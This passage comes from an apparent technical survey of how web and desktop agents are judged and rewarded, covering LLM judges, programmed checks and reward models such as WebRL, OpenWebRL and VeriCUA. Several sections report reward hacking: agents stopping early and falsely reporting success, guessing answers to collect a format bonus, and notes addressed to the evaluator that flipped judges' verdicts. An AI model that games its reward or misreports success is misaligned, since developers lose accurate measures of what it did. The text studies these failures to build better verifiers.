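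A VisualWebArena run shows the opposite error. The task was to select the product in the second row and second column of a page, but the Qwen agent clicked the second product in the first row. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave a judge called Astra the agent's actions, its reasoning and the final screenshot. When they asked whether the agent had probably succeeded, Astra accepted the run both times. When they asked whether the record supported success, Astra accepted neither this run nor one in which Claude had clicked the right product. The final screenshot showed a product page, and nothing in the record connected that product to its place in the grid. When they added the saved page layout, Astra rejected the Qwen run and accepted Claude's, whichever question they asked.

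A judge can also reject a success because it lacks information showing that two names refer to the same thing. In another task, the agent had to buy a "Development Laptop (PC)", which the confirmation page called a Dell XPS 13. When asked whether the agent had probably succeeded, Astra treated this as the wrong product until it received the product page that linked the two names.

### Screenshots, page text and side effects

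In 2025, Autonomous Evaluation, an older judge that uses only the final screenshot, reached 67.6% precision on AgentRewardBench, close to the 69.8% for GPT-4o with page text. The two judges also used different instructions, so the small gap may not come from the type of input.

The choice of screenshots mattered more. Xue and colleagues compared three GPT-4o judges on their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Agreement with people averaged 79.4% for the judge that received only the final screenshot, 83.6% for the one that received selected screenshots, and 73.9% for the one that received every screenshot and the agent's closing message.

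Long runs overload a judge with images, and the agent's closing message can mislead it. In one run, the agent said it had found cars near Kentwood, Michigan, but the cars it listed were in Wisconsin and California.

Side effects are still hard for recent models to detect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four prompted judges on 292 AgentRewardBench runs, 19 of which had side effects according to the experts. The judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 27% and 34%. Flagging every run would have scored about 12%. The same judges scored between 84% and 90% on unnecessary repetition.

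Judges can see repetition in the list of actions, but an unwanted change may leave no trace on the final page, and the task description doesn't indicate where to look for one. Subramanian's judges received no screenshots, which may have made such changes harder to detect. An agent trained on such verdicts would rarely lose reward for causing damage while completing its task.

### WebJudge and what its training added

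WebJudge, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, selects screenshots in three steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements stated in the task, such as a price limit.
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots rated 3 or higher are kept.
3. A language model receives the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

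WebJudge-7B replaces only the model in the second step, and a large general model still makes the final decision. Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B to imitate the descriptions and ratings of four larger models, so it didn't learn from whether runs succeeded or failed. It is therefore a trained part of a prompted judge, not an outcome reward model like SWE-RM.

The table shows the results on AgentRewardBench. For WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, the last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, between an agent's measured success rate and its success rate according to the experts.

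| Method | Precision | Recall | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, GPT-4o for every step | 73.7 | 71.2 | 5.9 |
| WebJudge-7B, with GPT-4o for the other steps | 75.7 | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini for every step | 82.0 | 47.8 | 10.5 |
| Success checks | 83.8 | 55.9 | 9.8 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of training, which raised precision by 2 points but lowered recall by 13. The main benefit is lower cost, because WebJudge-7B needs only two calls to a large model per run instead of one for nearly every screenshot.

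The 6-point gap makes the trained version look more accurate than it is, because false acceptances and missed successes cancel out. On WebArena, WebJudge-7B accepted 25 failures and missed 33 successes. It misjudged 58 of 310 runs, but accepted only 8 fewer runs than had actually succeeded.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. The training runs came from three agents on Online-Mind2Web. On runs by three other agents on that benchmark, the trained version agreed with people 86.0% of the time on average, compared with 84.1% for the untrained version (both used o4-mini for the final verdict), which is good evidence of transfer to new agents. On new benchmarks, the trained version was more cautious than the untrained one, and its recall on WorkArena++ was 27%, compared with 46% for the untrained version. Choosing screenshots evidently requires some knowledge of what counts as evidence in each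 kind of software.

### Corrected checks

*WebArena Verified* repairs the checks instead of replacing them with a judge. It audits all 812 tasks, rewrites ambiguous instructions and replaces text search with comparisons that allow for differences in format. When a task changes something on a site, the new checks verify the change in the site's stored data. On the one baseline agent tested, these changes reduced missed successes by about 11%.

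Agents must also answer in the fixed format described in ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation, stating what type of operation they performed, whether it succeeded and what data they found. The format reduces errors in reading the answer and can expose an agent that reached a plausible result by doing the wrong thing.

Requiring stricter evidence can also create new errors. Some of the new checks look for a particular browser request to the site. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that communicates with sites directly instead of clicking through pages. Baya could create the requested forum post, but the check did not detect it because the expected browser request was missing. To compare Baya fairly with browser agents, the paper uses WebArena's older outcome checks for these tasks but keeps the corrected instructions.

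Missed successes are still common on the older checks. Gan and colleagues had people review every GPT-5.5 run that the check rejected on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. In each of four experiments, the reviewers found 9 to 14 missed successes, which raised the agent's success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 points. The check had rejected 15% to 25% of the confirmed successes. The corrected rates may be too high, because nobody reviewed the runs that the check accepted.

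### Judges in 2026

In Subramanian's results, newer prompted judges make different errors from GPT-4o. The 292 runs come from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena, and each judge accepts a run if it puts the probability of success at 50% or higher. The last two judges are decision models, which are trained to answer questions about a text by giving a probability and write no explanation.

| Judge, November 2026 | Precision | Recall | AUC |
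|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3 | 54.3 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1 | 65.2 | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3 | 63.0 | 0.907 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9 | 34.8 | 0.874 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 77.4 | 70.7 | 0.921 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 65.3 | 88.0 | 0.887 |

GPT-4o accepted too many runs in 2025, but these newer general models accept too few, and their precision and recall now resemble those of the success checks. A developer could get a judge to accept more runs by lowering its threshold, since a judge with an AUC of 0.933 ranks most successes above most failures. But this AUC, like SWE-RM's, mostly compares runs of different tasks.

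The decision models are stronger evidence for training than WebJudge-7B is. They are general models rather than web-agent specialists, yet one of them, pplx-decider, separated successes from failures about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

A judge's design may matter more than its underlying model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* presents the Universal Verifier, which accepted almost no failed runs. WebJudge accepted at least 22% of them, and the judge from WebVoyager, an earlier web benchmark, accepted at least 45%. Giving the older judges the same underlying model as the Universal Verifier improved them only modestly. The human-labelled test set has only 246 runs, according to Browserbase's *Building verifiers for computer use agents*.

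Direct comparisons between judges and programmed checks now sometimes favour the judge. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge based on OpenAI's Codex disagreed with the programmed check on 71 of about 1,000 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces. Reviewers who did not know which method gave which verdict sided with the judge more often. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, they could not find errors that the judge and the check shared.

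### Measuring agents

An evaluation method distorts a comparison between agents most when it makes more errors on one agent than on another. On 300 shared AgentRewardBench tasks, Wang and colleagues found that Claude led Qwen by 10.67 points according to the experts but by only 0.67 points according to the checks. On WebArena, for example, experts counted 43 successes for Claude and 26 for Qwen, while the check counted 24 and 23.

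The wording of a judge's instructions can have a similar effect. Claude led by 8.33 points when the judge Astra had to predict whether each run had probably succeeded, but by only 1.33 points when Astra had to decide whether the record supported success. The effect was smaller with the two other judges, and in some settings it could have been due to chance.

Making each agent's score more accurate can make the comparison between agents less accurate. In one case, measured against the success checks, the judge underestimated Qwen's success rate by 6.50 points and Claude's by 5.83, so its estimate of the difference was off by 0.67 points. After a standard correction, Qwen's rate was underestimated by 1.52 points and Claude's was overestimated by 5.37. Both scores were closer to the checks, but the estimated difference was off by 6.89 points.

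Wang and colleagues instead recommend labelling both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks *S* and using the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_S + \hat\beta\,(\bar Z - \bar Z_S)$$

*Ȳ*_S is the difference between the agents on the sample according to experts. *Z̄*_S is the difference on the same sample according to the judge, and *Z̄* is the judge's difference on all tasks. The weight *β* reflects how well the judge's differences predict the experts'. Suppose experts put Claude 14 points ahead on the sample, while the judge puts it 12 points ahead there and 8 overall. The sample probably favours Claude, so a weight of 0.5 lowers the estimate from 14 points to 12.

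With 50 labelled tasks, this method reduced mean squared error by 17–37% compared with using expert labels alone. It confidently identified Claude as the better agent in 48–62% of samples, up from 41%. So even a lead of more than 10 points is easy to miss with 100 expert-labelled runs.

### Selecting runs and training on them

Which error harms selection more depends on the number of attempts. The table compares a selector that has the check's error rates with one that has GPT-4o's. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent succeeds in 38% of them, as agents did on WebArena. Each selector picks at random among the attempts it accepts, or among all attempts if it accepts none.

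| Selector | Success with 4 attempts | Success with 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, like the check | 63% | 74% |
| Lenient, like GPT-4o | 66% | 70% |

With four attempts, the strict selector often rejects every success. With eight, it usually accepts at least one, so its higher precision matters more.

False acceptances are also the more direct danger when developers filter runs for fine-tuning. On WebArena, 21% of the runs that the success check accepted were failures, compared with 30% of those GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o is more lenient, though, so it would also supply more good examples, 106 instead of 64. A developer with plenty of runs should prefer the stricter success check, but one with few successes may lose too many of them by using it.

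In reinforcement learning, the choice between the success check and the GPT-4o judge depends on whether the agent can learn to cause their errors. If errors were random, the useful signal would be the average reward for a success minus the average reward for a failure. On WebArena, this difference is 0.54 − 0.09 = 0.45 for the check and 0.89 − 0.24 = 0.65 for GPT-4o, so the agent would learn more per run from the lenient GPT-4o judge.

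But a judge's false acceptances often have causes that an agent can discover. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, distorted judges' verdicts. Subramanian took wrong answers to ordinary text tasks and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts for the four general models, but 32% for the decision model Kev-4B and 49% for another decision model. An agent rewarded by such a judge could learn to write persuasive notes instead of completing tasks. A check that misses successes because of their format mostly teaches the agent to use the expected format, which wastes training but does less harm.

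A judge with few exploitable errors can still replace a programmed check. *SeekJudge* reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning on its judge's verdicts did at least as well on test tasks as agents trained on the programmed checks.

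## WebRL and OpenWebRL: training web agents on a learned verdict

When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the judge's mistakes affect what the agent learns as well as its measured score. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained web agents this way because they ran out of tasks with success checks. WebArena-Lite, the version of WebArena they used, has about 1,200 training tasks, each with a check. A language model can write thousands more tasks, but these don't come with checks.

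### A reward model that extends the checks

To get training data for the reward model, Qi and colleagues reworded the existing tasks, swapped the names of places and products, and adjusted the checks to match. Several agents attempted these tasks, and the checks labelled their runs. With the original examples, this gave 12,200 labelled runs.

WebRL's reward model has 8 billion parameters. It receives the instruction, the agent's past actions and the code of the final web page, and answers YES or NO. The reward is 1 if YES is the more probable answer and 0 otherwise. A run therefore gets the same reward whether the probability of YES is 51% or 99%, whereas SWE-RM uses the probability itself as the score. Including only the final page keeps the input short but leaves out evidence from earlier pages. If the agent has to compare two products, for example, the final page may show only one.

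Qi and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with that of three prompted judges from the same period.

| Judge | Test tasks, labelled by checks | 100 runs, labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| WebRL's reward model | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, same input | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a captioning model | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4V (screenshots) | 71.2 | 70.5 |

The second column is better evidence, because a model trained on the checks' labels could score well in the first column by learning the checks' mistakes. But 100 runs is a small sample, and the paper doesn't report precision or recall.

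Precision would matter most early in training, when successes are rare. If the reward model correctly labels 80% of successes and 80% of failures, half of the runs it rewards are failures when the agent succeeds in 20% of its runs. That share falls to about a quarter once the agent succeeds in 42%.

### Turning failed tasks into new ones

WebRL trains in eight phases. At the start of each, GPT-4o writes new tasks based on ones the agent has failed. A critic model uses each task's starting page to estimate the agent's chance of success, and keeps tasks with scores between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o then removes tasks that are impossible on WebArena's sites. The agent attempts 500 of the remaining tasks, and the reward model accepts or rejects each run. Accepted runs are stored as examples for later phases, and GPT-4o bases the next set of tasks on those whose runs were rejected.

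The verdicts therefore also affect what the agent practises. If the reward model wrongly rejects a run, GPT-4o may write more tasks of a kind the agent can already do. If the reward model wrongly accepts a failed run, that run goes into the store, and the agent may train on it again. The critic learns from the same verdicts, so repeated errors can distort its estimates of difficulty.

To see how one verdict changes training, let *V*(*s*) be the critic's estimate of the chance of success from state *s*, and *r*_T the final verdict. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the advantage of an action before the last step is

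$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_T - V(s_t)\big)$$

Suppose a click raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. If the reward model accepts the run, the click's advantage is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If it rejects the run, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so one wrong verdict is enough to make training discourage a useful click. The size of the change depends on the loss,

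$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t)} - A_t\right)^2\right]$$

where π is the probability of the action under the agent in training and π_ref its probability under the agent from the previous phase. With *β* = 1, an advantage of 0.4 pulls the click towards being 1.5 times as likely as before. With *β* = 0.1, the target is 55 times as likely. A larger *β* thus limits the damage from a wrong verdict, although it also slows learning from right ones. Qi and colleagues found that performance dropped at *β* = 0.01, which they attribute to overfitting.

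After the eight phases, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B solved 42.4% of the 165 test tasks, up from 20.6% after imitation training alone. Programmed checks scored these results, so the agent had not merely learned to satisfy the reward model. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) later measured 38.8% for the released agent, or six fewer tasks.

The curriculum clearly helped, since a version that kept training on the first phase's tasks improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower level. The value of the trained reward model is less clear, because Qi and colleagues did not train an agent with one of the GPT-4 judges for comparison.

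### OpenWebRL: rewards on live websites

WebArena's sites are private copies, so a program can inspect them. On live websites, a developer can't read the database behind a page, and the right answer may change from day to day. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on live sites and by default took its reward from GPT-4.1 prompted as a judge.

OpenWebRL's main agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that operates a browser from screenshots. OpenWebRL first fine-tuned this model on 412 runs by a much larger model, all of which GPT-4.1 had accepted, and then trained it on about 2,200 tasks with a form of GRPO. The reward for a run combines a format part and a success part as follows.

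| Run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct format, final answer given, judge accepts | +1 |
| Correct format, final answer given, judge rejects | 0 |
| Out of steps, or no final answer | 0, without calling the judge |
| Finished, but broke the required format | 0 |
| Ended by repeated format errors | −1 |

If the judge times out or the browser system fails, training can exclude the run so that the agent doesn't learn from faults it didn't cause.

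The agent makes five attempts at each task. If the judge accepts two, rejects two, and the fifth ends in format errors, the advantages are +1.07 for each accepted attempt, −0.27 for each rejected one and −1.60 for the fifth. Training therefore pushes the agent to finish in the correct format even when it is likely to fail.

The judge receives the task, the final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of actions with their effects. In one run, the user wanted the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The agent filtered a directory for five-star ratings and named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The answer didn't reveal that the site had searched around Quincy, Washington, instead of the requested zip code, but the screenshots did, and the judge rejected the run.

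### Replacing GPT-4.1 with a smaller judge

A typical training run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 trajectories collected during reinforcement learning. The judge is a generative reward model because it learned to reproduce both GPT-4.1's verdicts and its explanations.

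On 500 other runs, the small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time, with an F1 score of 92.1%. It matched GPT-4.1 more closely than WebJudge-7B, GPT-4o and a general 32-billion-parameter model did. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 150 to 200 of the runs. If the 51 disagreements were split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the small judge accepted about one in seven of the runs GPT-4.1 rejected.

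This measures how closely the small judge matches GPT-4.1, including its mistakes, not how often it is right. *Weblica* (2026), which used GPT-4o to reward web agents, compared its judge's verdicts with human judgments and found 88% agreement.

The more direct test is to train an agent on each judge. The table shows percent success on three sets of live-web tasks.

| Judge used in training | WebVoyager (595 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300) | DeepShop (150) | Average |
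|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Distilled 8B judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

The averages are almost equal because two differences cancel out. The agent trained with GPT-4.1 solved about 31 more WebVoyager tasks, while the agent trained with the distilled judge solved seven more DeepShop tasks. If every task counts equally, the scores are 70.6% with GPT-4.1 and 68.4% with the distilled judge, up from 54.8% before reinforcement learning. The distilled judge produced about 86% of the improvement that GPT-4.1 did, without the API fees.

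Prompted judges also decided these final scores, GPT-4o on two benchmarks and o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web. These models differ from the training judges, but an agent that became better at convincing language models in general would still score higher. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 rejected runs and attributed 9% to flawed tasks or judging errors. They do not report a similar review of accepted runs, which would show how often the agent got credit for failed runs.

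On AgentRewardBench, where experts supplied the labels, the distilled judge had a recall of 72.5% and a precision of 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted were failures. The paper describes the judge's recall and F1 score as the best overall, but its table gives GPT-4o a recall of 80.3% and an F1 score one point higher than the judge's. The benchmark's runs come from different agents and lack most of the messages about each action's effect that the judge had in training. On these runs, it did about as well as an ordinary prompted judge.

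### Training on checks alone

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used WebRL's setting without the reward model. It trained an agent with GRPO on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set, with the benchmark's own checks as the only reward. Llama-3.1-8B started from the same 20.6% after imitation training and reached 44.8%.

That is 74 test tasks, compared with 70 for WebRL, whose agent had also practised on 4,000 generated tasks. An agent could therefore reach this level without generated tasks or a learned verdict. The two projects used different training algorithms, so the small difference is not evidence that checks are the better reward. The checks have faults too, as Gan and colleagues found when they reviewed rejected runs on the same test set, but the agent still improved.

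A developer can write a check when the right outcome is known beforehand and a program can read the state the agent leaves. The developer also has to host the sites and reset them between runs. *WEBSERV* (2025) points out that WebAgent-R1's agents may share one web server, which can make training unstable. If one agent edits a product's price while another is looking it up, the second can fail even if it did everything right. Giving each agent a separate copy of the site prevents this but takes more computing power.

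Simulated services make checks easier to produce. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon. For general tool use, they started from 10,000 synthetic tasks in 1,000 environments, each with a database and about 35 tools. In one task, the agent has to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When the agent stops, a program inspects the database and returns 1 or 0.

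The original version of these tasks included a language model judge to compensate for faults in the environments. Chang and colleagues dropped the judge and removed tasks that neither their model nor a stronger one solved, because those were the most likely to be broken. They also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for their model to learn from. Only about 2,000 tasks remained, so a developer who relies on checks may need several times as many tasks as the agent will train on.

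Training on the remaining tasks raised the model's success rate from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks. The next stage trained the model on coding and command-line tasks, again using only programmed tests.

For web research, Chang and colleagues did use a prompted judge, because a correct answer can take many forms. The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares the agent's answer with a reference. An early version of the reward also included a bonus for any answer in the right format, which the agent learned to collect by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for a positive reward. They acknowledge that an agent could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory.

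They also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, because that step can make chance differences in the judge's scores count as much as real successes. In two training runs that differed only in this choice, the run without the division was more accurate at every comparison. Its accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the run with it.

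The order of Rufus-Air's training stages reflects how easily a model could game each reward. Mathematics and programming, where programs check the answers, come early. The only stage with a learned reward model, which scores the general quality of answers, comes last, so that the model being trained spends less time learning from it.

### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

Best-of-*n* selection does not change the agent, so a judge's mistake matters only when the agent happens to produce a run that triggers it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, including behaviour the judge rewards by mistake.

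For example, suppose an agent makes a real attempt at a hard task in 99% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those. In the other 1%, it stops early and falsely reports success. The judge accepts 90% of these false reports but makes no other mistakes. When the judge picks the best of four runs, at most 4% of tasks have a false report among the candidates, so this error does little harm.

Now suppose the developer repeatedly trains the agent to imitate the runs that the judge accepts. For the table, we assume that the agent copies the mix of approaches in those runs exactly but doesn't get better at the tasks.

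| Rounds of training | Runs with a false report | Runs the judge accepts | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 1.2% |

The agent's success rate as scored by the judge has risen sevenfold, while its real success rate has fallen almost to zero. On easy tasks, where proper attempts succeed 80% of the time, false reports would rise to only 1.4% after three rounds, because proper attempts earn the reward nearly as often as false reports do.

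Yang and colleagues observed this pattern in a web agent. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it to judge, the agent's reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate in evaluation was much lower. They call this reward hacking, although they don't describe what the agent did to satisfy the judge. The distilled judge has about the same number of parameters, and training with it stayed stable. Training it on GPT-4.1's verdicts evidently removed the mistakes this agent could exploit in a run of that length. An agent trained for longer might find others. An unsuitable reward model can also make training collapse, as SWE-RM's badly calibrated rival did.

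GRPO gives a wrong acceptance more weight on hard tasks. If all five attempts fail and the judge rejects them all, OpenWebRL discards the group because the rewards are identical. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the group stays in training and that attempt gets an advantage of +2, while the other four get −0.5 each. On an easier task with three real successes, one wrong acceptance and one rejection, the wrongly accepted attempt gets only +0.5. A judge that accepts 10% of failures would accept at least one attempt in 41% of groups where all five fail.

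Training only on accepted runs gives less protection, because the agent never learns to avoid what the judge rejects. In OpenWebRL, success with this method fell below 30%, while the GRPO-trained agent passed 50%. The researchers also chose groups of runs differently for the two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out rejected runs. Still, *WebGym* (2026) used a version of accepted-only training to raise a web agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9%.

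Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaws a model exploits first. Their experiments used mathematics problems rather than tool-use tasks, and a language model judge provided the only reward. Models first exploited the flaw for which the rate at which they already produced it, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it, was highest. In the main experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict it. To make the flaws common enough, the researchers had to plant them in the starting models, so the results are weak evidence of how often exploitation would arise naturally.

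If the same holds for web agents, the 89.8% agreement between OpenWebRL's two judges is a poor guide to whether the smaller one is safe to train on. A developer would learn more by sampling runs from the agent about to be trained, having people check the ones the judge accepts, and looking for recurring types of failure.

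## VeriCUA: a reward model that inspects the computer before it judges

WebRL's reward model received the code of the final web page, and OpenWebRL's judge received three screenshots. On a desktop computer, such records may not show the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to export a presentation as an image file. The last screenshot shows the presentation program, but not whether the file exists or what it contains. *VeriCUA* (October 2026) describes a reward model that can open the folder and check the file before it gives a verdict.

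The record can also fail to show cheating. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) report in *BenchShield* that a detector limited to transcripts was 36% accurate at telling which runs had exploited a flaw in their evaluation, while a system that also used evidence from the evaluation software was 96% accurate.

### Judging from screenshots alone

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tested how well judges do when they see only the record of a run. It has 272 runs by seven desktop agents, and expert annotators labeled 139 of them successes. With lenient instructions, the best single judge, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5V, was right about 82% of the time, accepting 93% of successes and 29% of failures. With strict instructions, it was right about 80% of the time, accepting 77% of successes and 17% of failures.

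SE-WSM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 860 runs of 43 tasks in Chrome, did much worse. Across the benchmark's ten kinds of software, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for its base model and 51% for always answering "success".

The team also took three verdicts on each run and accepted them only when all three agreed. The published percentages imply that this method gave a verdict on 178 of the 272 runs and was right on 92% of those. It gave no verdict on the other 94, so an agent in training would learn nothing from about a third of its runs.

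Only one of the 53 GLM-4.5V errors that the team examined came from something no screenshot could show, the size of a compressed image file. The team attributed 19 of the others to faulty reasoning, 16 to misread screenshots, 9 to misunderstood actions and 8 to ignorance of the software. The count of hidden results may be too low, because the annotators judged runs collected earlier and could also have missed a failed save that a screenshot hid. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used programs that examine the machine to label 321 desktop runs. They classed only 40 of the tasks as ones that a judge can usually assess from the screen.

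### A Judge that asks and a Probe that looks

VeriCUA divides the work between two models. The Judge, which the researchers train, decides what to check and when to stop. The Probe, an existing model for operating computers, carries out the checks.

1. The Judge receives the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
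2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any check is violated, the verdict is failure. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe.
3. The Probe operates the machine in the state the agent left it, for up to 15 actions. It returns an updated status for the checks and the screenshots that support it.
4. The Judge updates its verdict, and may send the Probe back once more.

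The researchers keep the Probe frozen, so any improvement has to come from the Judge's requests. The wording of a request can matter a lot. In one task, the agent had to disable a slide program's Presenter Console. An untrained Judge stated only this condition in its request, and the Probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. The trained Judge added that the setting was in the options menu, and the Probe confirmed it in two steps.

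The researchers first trained the Judge to imitate Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Kimi-K2.6 judged runs of OSWorld's desktop tasks, and the researchers kept about 1,270 examples in which its verdict matched the success check. They then trained the Judge by reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks.

### One attempt per final state

GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point. An agent can do this because a developer can reset its machine to the start of the task. But the Judge starts from whatever state the agent left, which is hard to copy. Repeating the agent's actions may produce a different state, and two machines with identical screenshots may differ in ways that matter, such as whether an edit was saved. The Probe's clicks also change the state. VeriCUA therefore allows only one verification attempt per final state.

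With a single attempt, there is no second one to show whether the Probe was necessary. The reward has to supply that information.

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None, or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the Judge's verdict would be right with probability *p* before probing and *q* afterwards. Leaving aside attempts that end without a verdict, the expected rewards are

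$$\text{stop: } 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } q - 0.3$$

If *p* is 0.6 and probing would raise it to 0.8, the expected reward is 0.32 for stopping and 0.50 for probing. But once *p* exceeds 0.82, stopping has the higher expected reward even if probing would guarantee a correct verdict. The Judge therefore learns to accept up to an 18% chance of error to avoid an inspection. A developer who cares more about accuracy than about avoiding inspections could narrow the gap between the +1.0 and +0.7 rewards.

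VeriCUA calculates advantages with the same formula as GRPO, but it compares each reward with those of other final states in the same batch. For four attempts with rewards of 1.0, 0.7, −0.7 and −0.3, the advantages are +1.18, +0.75, −1.25 and −0.68. This needs no copies of the machine, but the advantage then depends on the difficulty of the case as well as the Judge's skill. Recognising an obvious success gets a high advantage, while a sensible inspection of a difficult case may get a negative one. With GRPO, all the attempts in a group would face the same case, so its difficulty would cancel out.

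### Finding one slide without notes

In another task, the agent had to put a user's prepared remarks for a talk in the notes of every slide. GPT-5.4, used as an untrained Judge, prompted the Probe for a slide-by-slide comparison. The Probe kept scrolling, and GPT-5.4 never reached a verdict. The trained Judge prompted the Probe to look for a slide with no notes. The Probe found one, which proved that the agent had failed.

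For example, suppose a presentation has ten slides and the agent left three without notes. A Probe that opens slides in random order will find one without notes after 2.75 slides on average, while a full comparison covers all ten. If the agent succeeded, every slide has notes and the Probe has to open all ten, so the strategy reduces checking the most on failed runs.

It can also miss failures. A search for empty notes would not catch a slide whose notes belong to a different slide. To confirm a success, the Judge must still make the full comparison that it skipped here.

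### How much of the gain transferred?

The researchers trained the Judge only on OSWorld but also tested it on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, and on the hard part of WebArena-Verified. The table shows each judge's percent agreement with each benchmark's success checks. Every judge gave four verdicts on each of 414 runs from OSWorld and 100 runs from each of the other two benchmarks.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
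|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with two examples | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 68.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| 4B, untrained | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| 4B, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| 2B, untrained | 66.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 62.2 |
| 2B, trained | 77.8 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 70.8 |
| 1B, untrained | 52.3 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| 1B, trained | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter Judge's agreement by 8.3 points on OSWorld, 4.0 on MobileWorld and 1.3 on WebArena-Verified. About half of the OSWorld gain transferred to phones and 15% to the web. The OSWorld gain is too large to be noise, but the other two amount to 16 and 5 extra correct verdicts out of 400, and either could be due to chance.

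The smaller Judges kept more of their gains, about two thirds for the 2B model and three quarters for the 1B model, but they also had more basic skills to learn. The untrained 1B model agreed with the web checks only 40.5% of the time, less often than a coin flip would. It probably gave many answers with no usable verdict, and the ability to finish an answer transfers easily.

After training, all three Judges scored between 62.0% and 62.8% on WebArena-Verified. If about 62 of the 100 runs had failed, a judge that always answered "failure" would have done as well. The paper doesn't report how many of the phone and web runs succeeded, so we can't rule this out. Always answering "failure" would have beaten four of the eight judges that *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared on 361 desktop runs by a weak agent. That agent succeeded 22.4% of the time, so the answer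 "failure" would have agreed with the success checks on 77.6% of the runs.

On OSWorld, where VeriCUA trained, the 4B Judge beat GPT-5.4 by only 0.6 points. It led by 11.3 and 4.3 points on the other benchmarks, but most of that lead did not come from training, because the same model was already ahead by 7.3 and 3.0 points before any training.

The paper concludes that strategy matters more than model size, because untrained Judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all averaged between 68% and 70%. On OSWorld, however, GPT-5.4 without examples beat the untrained 4B model by 8 points, about as much as training added. Their averages were similar because GPT-5.4 did worse on phones.

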